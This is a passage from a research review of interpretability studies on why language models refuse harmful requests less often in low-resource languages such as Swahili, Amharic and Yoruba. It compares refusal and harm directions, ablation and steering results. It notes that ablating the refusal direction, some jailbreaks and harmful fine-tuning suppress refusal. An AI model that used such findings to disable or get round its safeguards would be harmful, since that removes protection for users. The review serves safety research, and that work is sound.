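| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.8 | 0.75 | 27% |

The other four axes had margins near or below zero outside English. In Aya, for example, the second axis had an average margin of −0.4, with negative margins in Japanese and Korean. Adding this axis to strengthen refusal in English could therefore weaken the separation in those two languages.

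The procedure rewarded axes that worked in several languages, so it isn't surprising that one of them did. The other four are more informative because they didn't transfer despite having the same reward. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional.

Even on the first axis, margins were near zero for Swahili and the lowest tier in all three models. This is compatible with the finding that the English direction controls refusals in Yoruba. The margin is an average over all harmful requests, most of which a model may answer, whereas ablating the direction changes only the replies to requests the model would have refused. The direction can therefore strongly affect those few replies even if the average harmful request hardly activates it.

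All of this evidence is correlational, as Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge. They measured activations but didn't change them to see whether the models' replies would change.

### The retained component in four African languages

Machine translation is a weak point in most of these studies, because a bad translation could blur the difference between harmful and harmless requests before they reach the model. Oppong and colleagues reduced this risk by involving native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They used Google Translate to translate Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline. The native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second version of each harmful prompt that fitted local culture and usage, and reviewed each other's work.

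The study compares two differences in means: unsafe minus safe prompts in English, and unsafe minus safe prompts in the other language. Its main measure is the retained component, the percentage of the English difference that the other language recovers:

retained component = 100 × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

Suppose the English difference is (4, −3) and the Hausa difference is (2, 1). Their dot product is 8 − 3 = 5, and the English vector's dot product with itself is 25, so Hausa retains 5/25, or 20%, of the English difference. A value of 100% would mean that harmfulness shifts activations as far along the English direction in Hausa as it does in English. A negative value would mean that it shifts them the opposite way, toward the harmless side.

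The table gives the retained component at layer 16 for the literal translations, followed by the localised versions.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

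Apart from Swahili in Llama, every value is below 10%, and half of the twelve values for literal translations are negative. Without the Swahili result in Llama, the average for literal translations is 0.2%, so harmful prompts in these languages are, on average, about as far along the English direction as safe ones.

The exception fits the judgment of the native speakers, who read the models' replies and found that Llama refused harmful prompts comparatively well in Swahili. But the exception is hard to reconcile with Ifebi and colleagues' finding that the first refusal axis had a margin near zero in Swahili in all their models, including Llama.

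### A shorter difference that points elsewhere

Dividing the retained component by the cosine, which Oppong and colleagues also report, gives the length of the other language's vector as a fraction of the English vector's length. For the literal translations, this fraction averages 46% and ranges from 28% (Amharic in Qwen2.5) to 60% (Twi in Qwen2.5).

The difference between harmful and safe prompts is about half as strong in these languages. If the difference vectors pointed in the same direction as the English one, the retained component would be between 28% and 60%. The retained component is mostly near zero because the vectors are nearly perpendicular to the English one. At layer 16, direction accounts for much more of the loss than length does.

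In small samples, random noise makes a difference in means longer and pushes its cosine with any other vector towards zero. The true Hausa difference may therefore be shorter than these figures suggest and closer in direction to the English one. Noise has less effect on the average retained component, because noise in the second language is as likely to raise the dot product as to lower it.

Ivanova saw a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-14B, where only the Belarusian direction was roughly parallel to the English one at layer 30. The Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir directions diverged substantially.

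### Culture, comprehension and tokenisation

The localised prompts were meant to test whether models miss harm because they lack cultural knowledge. They changed the retained component by no more than about 3 percentage points, and the cosine between the literal and localised differences was at least 0.95 in every case. Part of this similarity arises because both calculations subtract the same safe prompts, but the results give little reason to attribute the weak signal to culture. However, the prompts came from an English collection, so they don't include dangers that only a local person would think to ask about.

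Two versions of a question can have similar activations because they share a topic, so the similarity is not enough to support Oppong and colleagues' interpretation that the models encode the concepts but fail to connect them to refusal. A probe trained on Hausa prompts would better test whether the activations contain information about harm. The study used only probes trained on English, and their results were erratic. In Mistral, for instance, the probe often classified harmful Swahili prompts as unsafe, even though the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in Swahili pointed slightly away from the English one.

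Native speakers' comments on the replies suggest that the models' comprehension varies a lot. The speakers found that AfriqueQwen, a fourth model in the study, copied prompts and invented Bible verses in Twi, and that Qwen2.5 produced corrupted script in Amharic. A model can't represent a request as harmful if it doesn't understand it. But in one case Mistral gave a fluent, grammatical reply in Swahili that complied with a harmful request, so poor comprehension can't explain every failure. Oppong and colleagues also warn that tokenisers break Amharic into so many pieces that the fragmentation may distort the activations before the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

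Their study is also correlational, and it includes no language besides English in which the models reliably refuse. They say no suitable moderately resourced language exists for models of this size, but when Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, it complied with only 3.8% of harmful requests in Russian and 6.1% in Arabic. Measuring the retained component in those languages would show how much of the English signal a model needs to refuse. If Russian retained 80%, the values near zero in Hausa would be a plausible cause of the failures there. If it retained only 15%, a model could refuse reliably with a low retained component, and we would have to look elsewhere for the cause of the Hausa failures.

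## Can a model recognise harm and still not refuse?

At least in English, a model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on its harmfulness signal.

Aziz and colleagues argue that something similar happens in low-resource languages without any attack. They think a harmful request in Swahili produces a usable harm signal, but one too weak to trigger refusal. Ifebi and colleagues call this subthreshold activation, though they apply the idea mainly to their third resource tier. If Aziz and colleagues are right, developers could lower the signal strength required for refusal, and may not need to teach the model what harm looks like in Swahili.

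### A fixed threshold with shifted scores

A model could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly and still answer most of the harmful ones. In an invented example, a model refuses any request with a harmfulness score above 6, whatever the language, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of harmful requests | 10 | 5 |
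| Average score of harmless requests | 2 | −1 |
| AUC | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| Harmful requests refused | over 99.9% | 16% |
| Harmless requests refused | under 0.1% | almost none |

In the second language, the threshold is one standard deviation above the average score for harmful prompts. If those scores follow a bell curve, only about 16% of them exceed the threshold, and the AUC doesn't measure this problem.

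The distance between the groups has also shrunk, from 8 to 6, but this doesn't cause the failure. If the averages were 9 and 3, the distance would still be 6 and the model would refuse 99.9% of the harmful requests.

In the second language, either lowering the threshold to 2 or adding 4 to every score would fix the problem. But adding 4 in English would raise the harmless average to 6, and the model would refuse half of all harmless requests, so the right correction depends on the language.

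### The evidence from 23 languages

To test whether real models behave like this, Aziz and colleagues first computed a harmfulness direction using only requests pooled from ten high-resource languages. If models stored no information about harm for requests in low-resource languages such as Swahili or Khmer, or stored it along an unrelated direction, projecting those requests onto this direction should fail to separate harmful from harmless ones.

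They then checked that the direction affects refusal by ablating it at each layer in turn while the models read harmful requests in high-resource languages. For each model they kept the layer where ablation reduced refusal most, which was layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, 20 in Gemma-2-9B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. With ablation at these layers, Qwen refused almost none of the requests, while Gemma and Llama each refused less than 15%. The pooled direction worked better than one derived from English alone in Qwen and Gemma, and equally well in Llama.

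At those layers, the harmfulness scores separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, and even the lowest values were far above 0.5. The 23 languages include some in which the models refused few harmful requests, such as Swahili in Qwen (22.9%) and Yoruba in Llama (20.8%).

The contrast is greatest in Amharic. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier from the high-resource directions and calibrated it with a few Amharic examples. Using Qwen's activations, it flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic requests, while Qwen refused 4.4%. The flag rate alone doesn't show that the classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones well, since it could be flagging many harmless ones too. Still, the classifier evidently detected information in the activations that did not lead Qwen to refuse.

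In all three models, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. To see whether this could explain the missing refusals, Aziz and colleagues added the direction to the activations, scaling it from 0 to 3 times its basic size. The models began refusing harmful requests again, but in Qwen, refusal peaked at a larger addition in the low-resource languages.

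This last result is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding such a direction can make a model refuse a request about yoga, so the returning refusals show only that the later steps leading to refusal still work in these languages, not that the model had registered any harm. A better test would check whether it takes a smaller addition to make the model refuse harmful requests than harmless ones.

### How much separation does an AUC of 0.85 imply?

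In the invented example, the two groups are so far apart that only the threshold matters. An AUC of 0.85 implies much more overlap. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and d is the distance between their averages in standard deviations, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The best threshold lies halfway between the averages, and the highest possible selectivity is

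2 × Φ(d / 2) − 1

The table shows what the best threshold could achieve at different AUCs.

| AUC | Distance between averages (d) | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
| 0.98 | 2.9 | 93% | 7% | 85 points |
| 0.99 | 3.3 | 95% | 5% | 90 points |

The three models' selectivity in high-resource languages averages about 87 points. A language would need an AUC of about 0.98 to match that with this score alone. In a language with an AUC of 0.85, moving the threshold would help, but the model would still answer many harmful requests or refuse many harmless ones. Weak separation would then be part of the problem, as Wang and colleagues suspected. These figures are only a guide, because real scores may not follow bell curves and a model can draw on more than one direction.

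The threshold account also fits poorly with Qwen's refusals in Amharic and Yoruba. If harmful requests generally score higher than harmless ones, a threshold on the score should catch a larger share of the harmful ones. Qwen refused 5.4% of harmless requests in Amharic and 39.8% in Yoruba. On the same assumptions, if the AUC were only 0.75, lower than in most of the languages, thresholds that gave those rates would catch about 26% of harmful requests in Amharic and about 76% in Yoruba. Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic and 43.5% in Yoruba.

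Qwen's refusals in these two languages therefore seem to depend on something other than the harmfulness score. Some may be statements that Qwen doesn't understand the language, like those Faruna's annotator found after steering models of similar size. The threshold account fits Gemma in Swahili much better, since nearly all the requests it refused there were harmful.

### Requests that stay unrefused

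The method that Aziz and colleagues built to repair refusals provides a stricter test. It adds the direction only to requests that their classifier flags as harmful. The amount added is the distance from the lower quartile of harmless scores to the upper quartile of harmful scores in high-resource languages. In the invented example, that would be about 9.3, which would raise a typical harmful request in the second language from 5 to about 14, far above the threshold of 6. The model should then refuse nearly every flagged request.

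After calibration with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, Gemma refused about 91% of harmful requests in low-resource languages. The classifier had flagged only 6.3% of the harmful requests that Gemma did not refuse.

Qwen and Llama left more harmful requests unrefused, about 37% and 52% respectively. The classifier had flagged 67.8% of these requests in Qwen and 50.3% in Llama. So in each model, roughly a quarter of all harmful low-resource requests were flagged and received the addition but were still not refused.

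Results on IndoSafety, the benchmark of prompts in Indonesian and related languages, follow the same pattern. The classifier missed only 5.9% of harmful prompts in Qwen and 5.5% in Llama, yet after the intervention Qwen still did not refuse 27.9% of the harmful prompts and Llama did not refuse 37.8%. On prompts about regional sensitivities, Qwen did not refuse 39.4% and Llama did not refuse 49.8%.

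A low score can't fully explain these cases. The addition might fade in later layers, or refusal might also depend on other directions that are weak in these languages. Some replies may have become incoherent, which GPT-4o-mini would count as non-refusals. The unrefused requests also tended to be closer to the classifier's threshold than those the intervention fixed, so at least some of them already had an ambiguous harm signal.

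### Llama's less regular shift

If low-resource languages all had roughly the same shift, one correction would work for all of them. Aziz and colleagues tested this by calibrating the classifier on one low-resource language and applying it to the others. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of harmful requests it catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Model | F1 in the calibration language | F1 in other low-resource languages |
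|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.628 |

With 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests, a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.70. In Gemma, a classifier calibrated in one language works almost perfectly in the others, while in Llama it does worse on average than flagging everything. Llama does encode harm information, since the classifier reaches 0.804 in the calibration language, but the position of that information seems to vary more between languages than in Gemma.

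When the repair method used no low-resource examples, it also lowered Llama's selectivity in low-resource languages from about 27 points to 19, but raised Qwen's and Gemma's. Llama also differed from the other models in Faruna's results, where forcing activations to a fixed position along the English refusal direction restored refusals in Mistral and Qwen with little harm to ordinary replies but overcorrected in Llama-3-8B.

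Model families may differ in what leads them to refuse, so one account of refusal may not fit every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models and finds that refusal follows harm in two of them, OLMo and GPT-OSS. In a third, it follows moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth is unclear. The study has causal evidence only for OLMo, and it doesn't settle why Llama behaves as it does in Amharic or Yoruba.

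### Harm, topic and style

Because the harmful and harmless requests in PolyRefuse come from different collections, the pooled direction could separate them partly by subject, vocabulary or style.

The ablation results don't rule this out, because one direction can mix several features. One part might trigger refusal while another tracks alarming words. Ablating the direction would stop refusals by removing the first part, but a high AUC in Khmer could come mostly from the second. We would then have good evidence that the direction controls refusal and that it sorts Khmer requests, but not that the same part does both.

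Aziz and colleagues also tried harmful prompts from two other collections. In Gemma, the best classifiers reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts) of 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety. But neither collection has matched harmless prompts, so the harmless prompts still came from Alpaca. A classifier that had learned to recognise Alpaca's everyday instructions could also score well on these tests.

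Performance on IndoSafety was weakest for misleading information, privacy leaks and overreliance on chatbots. Aziz and colleagues note that these prompts use less directly harmful wording than requests about weapons or illegal acts. We would expect this result if the direction responds partly to words.

Refusals may also depend on individual words. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, includes harmless prompts in English and six African languages. Models often refused close to half of them, with no clear difference between English and the other languages. The paper suggests that safety mechanisms may react more to unsafe-sounding words than to the sentence's meaning. A model could therefore have a high harmfulness score in Swahili because it recognises the Swahili word for "bomb", without identifying what the user intends to do with one.

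The title of the paper by Aziz and colleagues calls low-resource safety failures action failures, not representation failures, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. They conclude more narrowly that a complete absence of harm information cannot explain many of the failures. The AUCs support this conclusion, provided that the scores reflect harm and not just topic. But Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor separation, which is a weaker claim than complete absence. A harm signal can be present but still be weaker than in English and too low for the model's threshold.

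Aziz and colleagues also measured the score at the final token, where it may partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. The lower scores in Swahili might therefore be a result of the failure to refuse rather than its cause. Also measuring the score at the last token of the request would help show which is true.

### From harm to refusal in an Indian model

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, avoid two of these problems by measuring harm and refusal at different points and by pairing each of 100 harmful requests with a closely matched harmless one. They tested Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and Indian languages, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

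Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token.

The harm directions for different languages were almost parallel in the middle of the network. At layer 11, the cosine similarity was 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. A probe's accuracy at identifying the language of a prompt fell from 99.6% at layer 1 to 40% at layer 11, where chance is 17%. The shared harm direction thus appears where the activations contain the least information about language.

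Refusal appeared in later layers than harm and along a different direction. Kompella and Mahajan compared the model's activations when it refused with those when it complied. The difference grew towards the last layers and was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction throughout, with a cosine of at most 0.10.

They then added the harm direction at layer 10 to test whether it still influences refusal. Adding it once made refusal words more likely for about two layers, but the effect had vanished by the output. Adding it again for every token the model generated made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered. Adding a random direction of the same size made it refuse about 13%.

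The same addition made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests, a comparison the earlier tests with Qwen lacked. If the addition simply forced refusals, the model should have refused harmless requests about as often as harmful ones. It refused harmful requests far more often, so it must have represented them differently before the addition, even though it had answered them. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because a separate test of several layers gave 80% for the same layer and strength.

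Kompella and Mahajan suggest that the harm signal is misrouted in the later layers. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts whose use was most strongly related to harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. At layer 18, the last layer, at most two were shared, no more than expected by chance. They saw the same pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. Safety training in English might therefore strengthen experts that the model hardly uses when it replies in Tamil. This is a hypothesis, since they didn't reroute Tamil requests through the English experts to see whether refusals returned.

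They conclude that the gap isn't a failure to detect harm, but their measurements don't rule out a weaker harm signal in the Indian languages. The English harm direction had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages, and probes detected harm about 7 percentage points more accurately in English. Adding the harm direction restored refusal, which we would also expect if the original signal were too weak.

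Sarvam-30B is also a favourable case for finding shared representations, because its developers trained it for these languages. It reasoned mostly in Latin letters even when the request was in an Indian language, and by layer 9 its activations corresponded to English words such as "harmful". A model that understands Hindi well enough to reason about it in English may be very different from one that barely understands Amharic.

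### Refusal when the model understands the request

A model's activations can indicate that a request is harmful even when the model has not understood the request's goal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) therefore tests separately whether models can recover the goal of a harmful request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a size range that includes the models used by Aziz and colleagues, recovered 99.2% of goals in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% across four lower-resource languages. Other groups of models recovered 60.1% to 94.7% in those languages.

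The study then compares replies to the same requests in English and in the lower-resource languages, excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When the small models understood a request in the lower-resource language, 71.0% of their replies were harmful, compared with 67.9% in English. When they didn't understand it, the share was 53.7%, compared with 63.8% in English. Poor comprehension therefore made harmful replies less common, but the estimated refusal rate stayed near 25% in both English and the lower-resource languages, while failed or unusable replies rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

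These models rarely refused in English, so the study can't explain why a model would refuse in English but comply in Yoruba. It does show that a model can understand a harmful request and still not refuse it. It also suggests that a high AUC in a small model needs to be paired with a comprehension check, because the model may have been unable to state the purpose of many of the requests scored as harmful.

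## Why do the studies disagree, and does geometry predict which languages are unsafe?

In Swahili and Amharic, Aziz and colleagues can sort harmful requests from harmless ones by their scores along a direction taken from high-resource languages. Oppong and colleagues find almost none of the English direction in either language, apart from Swahili in Llama. The choice of models can't explain this, because both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen, they even measured at neighbouring layers, 15 and 16. But the methods differ in most other ways:

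| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues | Ifebi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Aya-Expanse-8B | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Layer | 15 (Qwen), 20 (Gemma), 10 (Llama) | 16 | all | where ablation works best |
| Token | final | final | last of the template | template token where ablation works best |
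| Source of the direction | ten high-resource languages | English | English for refusal, each language for harm | each language in turn |
| Harmful prompts | AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 | Do-Not-Answer | AdvBench | AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 |
| Harmless prompts | Alpaca, translated | separate collections for different languages | matched rewrites of the harmful prompts | Alpaca, translated |
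| Translation check | back-translation | correction by native speakers | none reported | back-translation |
| Measure | AUC along the shared direction | cosine, retained component | AUC of separate probes, silhouette, angles | cosine, silhouette |

Ivanova follows the last column, but with Qwen2.5-14B at layer 30 and a partial check of the translations through Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

### A small cosine with a high AUC

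Some of the disagreement comes from the measures the studies use. Suppose the difference between the average harmful and harmless requests is a vector of length 10 in both English and Swahili, and the two vectors have a cosine of 0.1. The Swahili averages are then 10 × 0.1 = 1 apart along the English direction. This is 10% of the English separation (the retained component), so most of the English signal seems to be missing.

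The AUC depends on how this gap compares with the spread of scores within each group. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the averages are 3.3 standard deviations apart, and the formula for bell curves gives

AUC = Φ(3.33 / √2) ≈ 0.99

Other invented values show that neither measure determines the other:

| Cosine | Gap along the English direction | Standard deviation | Retained component | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
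| 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 10% | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 10% | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 15 | 90% | 0.66 |

Oppong and colleagues don't report the spread, so we can't convert their figures into AUCs.

Silhouette scores can be similarly misleading because they use distances across all dimensions. If the gap is again 1 and activations vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each of 1,000 dimensions, two requests from the same group are typically 13.42 apart, and two from different groups 13.45 apart. The silhouette score is then about 0.003, even though one direction separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.99. Ivanova's score of 0.046 for Bashkir therefore doesn't rule out a usable harm signal.

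### Negative cosines and unmatched prompts

The example fails if the cosine is negative, because harmful requests would then score lower than harmless ones on average, and the AUC would normally be below 0.5. In the two models that both groups tested, Oppong and colleagues found negative cosines for Amharic in Llama (−0.15), Amharic in Qwen (−0.04) and Swahili in Qwen (−0.02). The Qwen values are small enough to be noise, but the Llama value is less likely to be. However, Aziz and colleagues report AUCs far above 0.5 in all the low-resource languages they tested.

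Differences in the prompts are the most likely cause of the disagreement. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from a prompt-safety dataset for English, a parallel corpus for Twi, an instruction set for Amharic, and the multilingual Aya collection for Hausa and Swahili. Their difference vectors therefore reflect harmfulness as well as any other differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as topic or grammar, and these other differences vary by language.

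Suppose harm contributes an identical part of length h in two languages, while the choice of collections contributes a part of length s that is unrelated between them. If all these parts are at right angles to each other, then

cosine = h² / (h² + s²)

When s is three times h, the cosine is 0.1, even though the model represents harm identically in both languages. If the parts that come from the collections point in roughly opposite directions, the cosine can be negative.

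The retained components are probably too low, but the AUCs from Aziz and colleagues may be too high. They use the same translated prompts in every language, so differences in style or topic between the harmful and harmless collections carry over to Swahili and could raise the AUC.

The harmful prompts also differ. Do-Not-Answer includes a request for an antidepressant prescription and a legal question about defamation, which a model might decline because it lacks the qualifications. In Qwen, the English vector's squared length is 234 in the comparison with Twi and 325 in the one with Swahili, so the English prompts probably varied too.

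The layers are also farther apart for Llama (10 and 16). Researchers could test the effect of the prompts by computing an AUC for Oppong and colleagues' prompts along the pooled direction, then recomputing the retained component with translated Alpaca instructions as the harmless set.

The apparent conflict over Swahili in Llama may be partly due to different units. Ifebi and colleagues describe Swahili's margin on their first refusal axis as near zero. But Llama's English margin on that axis is only 2.8, so the 27% of the English margin that Oppong and colleagues found would be about 0.8, which could look close to zero next to Qwen's English margin of 9.7.

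### Mixed failure and action failure

Ifebi and colleagues classify most failures as mixed, while Aziz and colleagues call them action failures. For Swahili, the two terms describe nearly the same finding. Both groups can detect harm in the activations and find that harmful requests project too weakly onto a direction linked to refusal. Aziz and colleagues emphasise the first result, and Ifebi and colleagues the second.

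The studies disagree more about Yoruba. Ifebi and colleagues infer from their late-layer probes that the representation of harm collapses, but Aziz and colleagues can still separate harmful from harmless Yoruba requests in the middle layers. Both could be right if the signal fades in later layers. But Ifebi and colleagues also use matched pairs, which remove many topic and style cues, so the higher AUCs in the other study may partly reflect those cues.

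The studies also disagree about whether a model can fail to refuse when the harm signal is strong. Ifebi and colleagues found no such failures. Aziz and colleagues found many harmful requests that their classifier flagged but the model still didn't refuse after they added the harmfulness direction. The table gives these as a percentage of all the harmful requests that the model still didn't refuse.

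| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 71% | 39% | 42% |
| Amharic | 77% | 46% | 0% |
| Khmer | 37% | 47% | 0% |
| Sinhala | 67% | 60% | 5% |
| Yoruba | 62% | 74% | 0% |

In Yoruba, most of the remaining failures in Llama and Qwen happened despite the added direction, while in Gemma the classifier had missed the harm in all of them. The type of failure in a language can therefore differ between models.

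### Translation retrieval and toxicity

If geometry causes the safety gap, safety training in English should carry over best to languages that the model represents most like English. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) found early evidence of this for toxic text. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a model to prefer the non-toxic continuation in each of 24,576 English pairs. They gave the model about 1,000 toxic openings in each of 17 languages and used an automatic classifier to score 25 continuations of each opening for toxicity.

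In mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the average chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. The improvement varied by language, and Li and colleagues tested whether geometry could predict it. They took 200 toxic prompts with translations in every language and measured how often they could identify a prompt's English version from the model's activations. This accuracy, averaged over layers, had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, measured by each prompt's most toxic continuation.

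They also identified a possible mechanism in 36 of mGPT's 196,608 MLP neurons, which were active on toxic prompts and promoted toxic words, often in several languages. Turning these neurons down reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English DPO also reduced their activity in all the languages. Suppressing these neurons should reduce toxicity less in languages where toxic prompts activate them less.

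The correlation leaves about half of the variation between languages unexplained (0.73² = 0.53). With 17 languages, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. Seven of the languages are Romance or Germanic, and these have both the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest falls in toxicity. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect a difference between close relatives of English and other languages.

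It's also unclear whether the finding applies to refusal. Li and colleagues contrast their results with earlier work in which training models to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly between languages. They had to leave out low-resource languages because the toxicity classifier doesn't support them.

### Does geometry predict refusal?

The 2026 paper on representation-space separability reports a strong correlation between poor separation and compliance with harmful requests. Published figures from Wang and colleagues and from Ivanova, each covering five languages, allow a rough check. If better separation makes a language safer, silhouette scores and compliance rates should have a strong negative correlation.

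| Data and model | Correlation | Correlation without Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | −0.64 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.05 | −0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | −0.94 | −0.92 |
| Ivanova, Qwen2.5-14B | −0.91 | −0.92 |

In Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation disappears when Yoruba is included. Even the strong correlations are imprecise because there are so few languages. For Ivanova's five languages, the 95% interval runs from about −0.99 to −0.2.

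The retained component does no better in the data of Oppong and colleagues. The next table shows their results for literal translations, averaged over models. The last column is the chance that the model produces one of a fixed list of refusal phrases.

| Language | Retained component | Chance of a standard refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 6.3% | 0.22% |
| Twi | 6.0% | 0.23% |
| Hausa | −0.4% | 3.57% |
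| Amharic | −2.2% | 0.18% |

Hausa has by far the highest chance of a refusal, despite retaining less of the English direction than Swahili or Twi. This doesn't support the idea that the retained component predicts which languages are safer, but it is only weak evidence against that idea, because refusal is so rare in all four languages and the list misses refusals phrased in other words or languages.

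Swahili fits the geometric account better in Ifebi and colleagues' results. Its low silhouette scores and small margins on the first refusal axis would have predicted its unusually high compliance rates in Qwen and Aya, but the probes' AUC would not have. Swahili is also less of an exception if we group it with Amharic and Yoruba, as Aziz and colleagues do, rather than with Turkish and Hindi. In Gemma, it has the highest refusal rate of their six low-resource languages.

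The link between harm and refusal signals also depends on the model. Ifebi and colleagues found a negative correlation across languages in Llama and Aya but a positive one in Qwen. With 18 languages, each correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, though related languages aren't fully independent data points. If we used the pattern in Qwen to predict refusal signals from harm signals in Llama and Aya, we would tend to rank the languages in the wrong order. Any geometric test of safety would therefore need checking against actual refusals in each model.

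### Weak geometry or weak general ability?

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that geometry causes the safety gap. A model that has seen little text in a language will usually represent it farther from English and understand it less well, and either could reduce refusals.

Li and colleagues note that the four languages with the smallest improvements (Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech) also had the least training text in mGPT. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) describes similar experiments with English training on a wide range of models. It concludes that the amount of pretraining text in each language best explains the differences in how much bias and toxicity fell. Both findings could be true, since more text may improve alignment, which may help safety training transfer. But more text could also improve transfer in some other way.

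An invented example shows how strong a misleading correlation could be. Suppose that the amount of text has a correlation of 0.9 with alignment and 0.9 with general ability, and that general ability has a correlation of 0.9 with safety. If alignment has no effect on safety and the relationships are linear, alignment and safety will still have a correlation of

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

This happens to equal the correlation that Li and colleagues found.

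In the data from Aziz and colleagues, models seem to be safer in languages where their general ability is higher. Across the four low-resource languages with exam scores, the correlation between exam score and selectivity is 0.60 in Qwen, 0.82 in Gemma and 0.76 in Llama. These figures are rough because there are few languages and many scores are close to what guessing would give. Ability can't be the only factor, because Llama scores higher than Gemma on the exam in all four languages but is less selective in each.

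Researchers could try to remove the effect of ability statistically, but they would need many more languages. Kargaran and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.90 between alignment and test results, which leaves only 19% of the variation in alignment independent of ability (1 − 0.90²). Estimating the separate effect of alignment with the same precision would therefore take about five times as many languages, or roughly 90 instead of 17. An imperfect measure of ability would still leave some confounding.

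### An experiment that could separate them

A better test would change the geometry without changing what the model understands. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) provides a useful template, although it isn't about safety. It adds a language's vector to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B to improve the model's answers to maths problems in that language. To test whether the choice of vector matters, the study replaces it with the nearest language's vector, the farthest language's vector, or a random direction, all of equal length.

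A version for refusal could work as follows:

1. Collect matched harmful and harmless requests in a low-resource language, have native speakers check them, and keep only those whose purpose the model can explain correctly.
2. Use neutral sentences and their translations to learn a transformation that moves the language's activations in a middle layer closer to the English ones. Leaving out harmful requests and refusals ensures that the transformation isn't simply a refusal direction.
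3. Apply the transformation at several strengths while the model reads the requests. As controls, move the activations equally far towards a nearby language, towards a distant language and in a random direction.
4. Test comprehension and exam performance again, and discard any strength that changes them.
5. Measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

If moving the activations towards English raises selectivity and the random control does not, geometry affects safety independently of the abilities tested. If selectivity doesn't change even though the harmful and harmless activations now match their English counterparts, weak geometry is unlikely to be the main cause.

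The type of transformation matters too. Adding the same vector to every request shifts all the harmfulness scores at that layer equally, so it tests whether the scores are too low for the model's threshold. A rotation can also change the direction of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so it tests whether that difference is misaligned with the English one.

Researchers could also run the experiment in reverse by moving English activations towards those of a low-resource language. The model understands English well, so if it still explained the requests correctly but refused fewer harmful ones, poor comprehension couldn't be the reason. Researchers would need to test Qwen and Llama separately, since the harm and refusal signals are related in opposite ways in the two models.

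## Does multilingual safety training close the gap?

Developers can try to close the gap before they know what causes it. The most direct remedy is to train the model on harmful requests in more languages, each paired with a safe reply. Other methods train the model to behave in its weaker languages as it already does in English.

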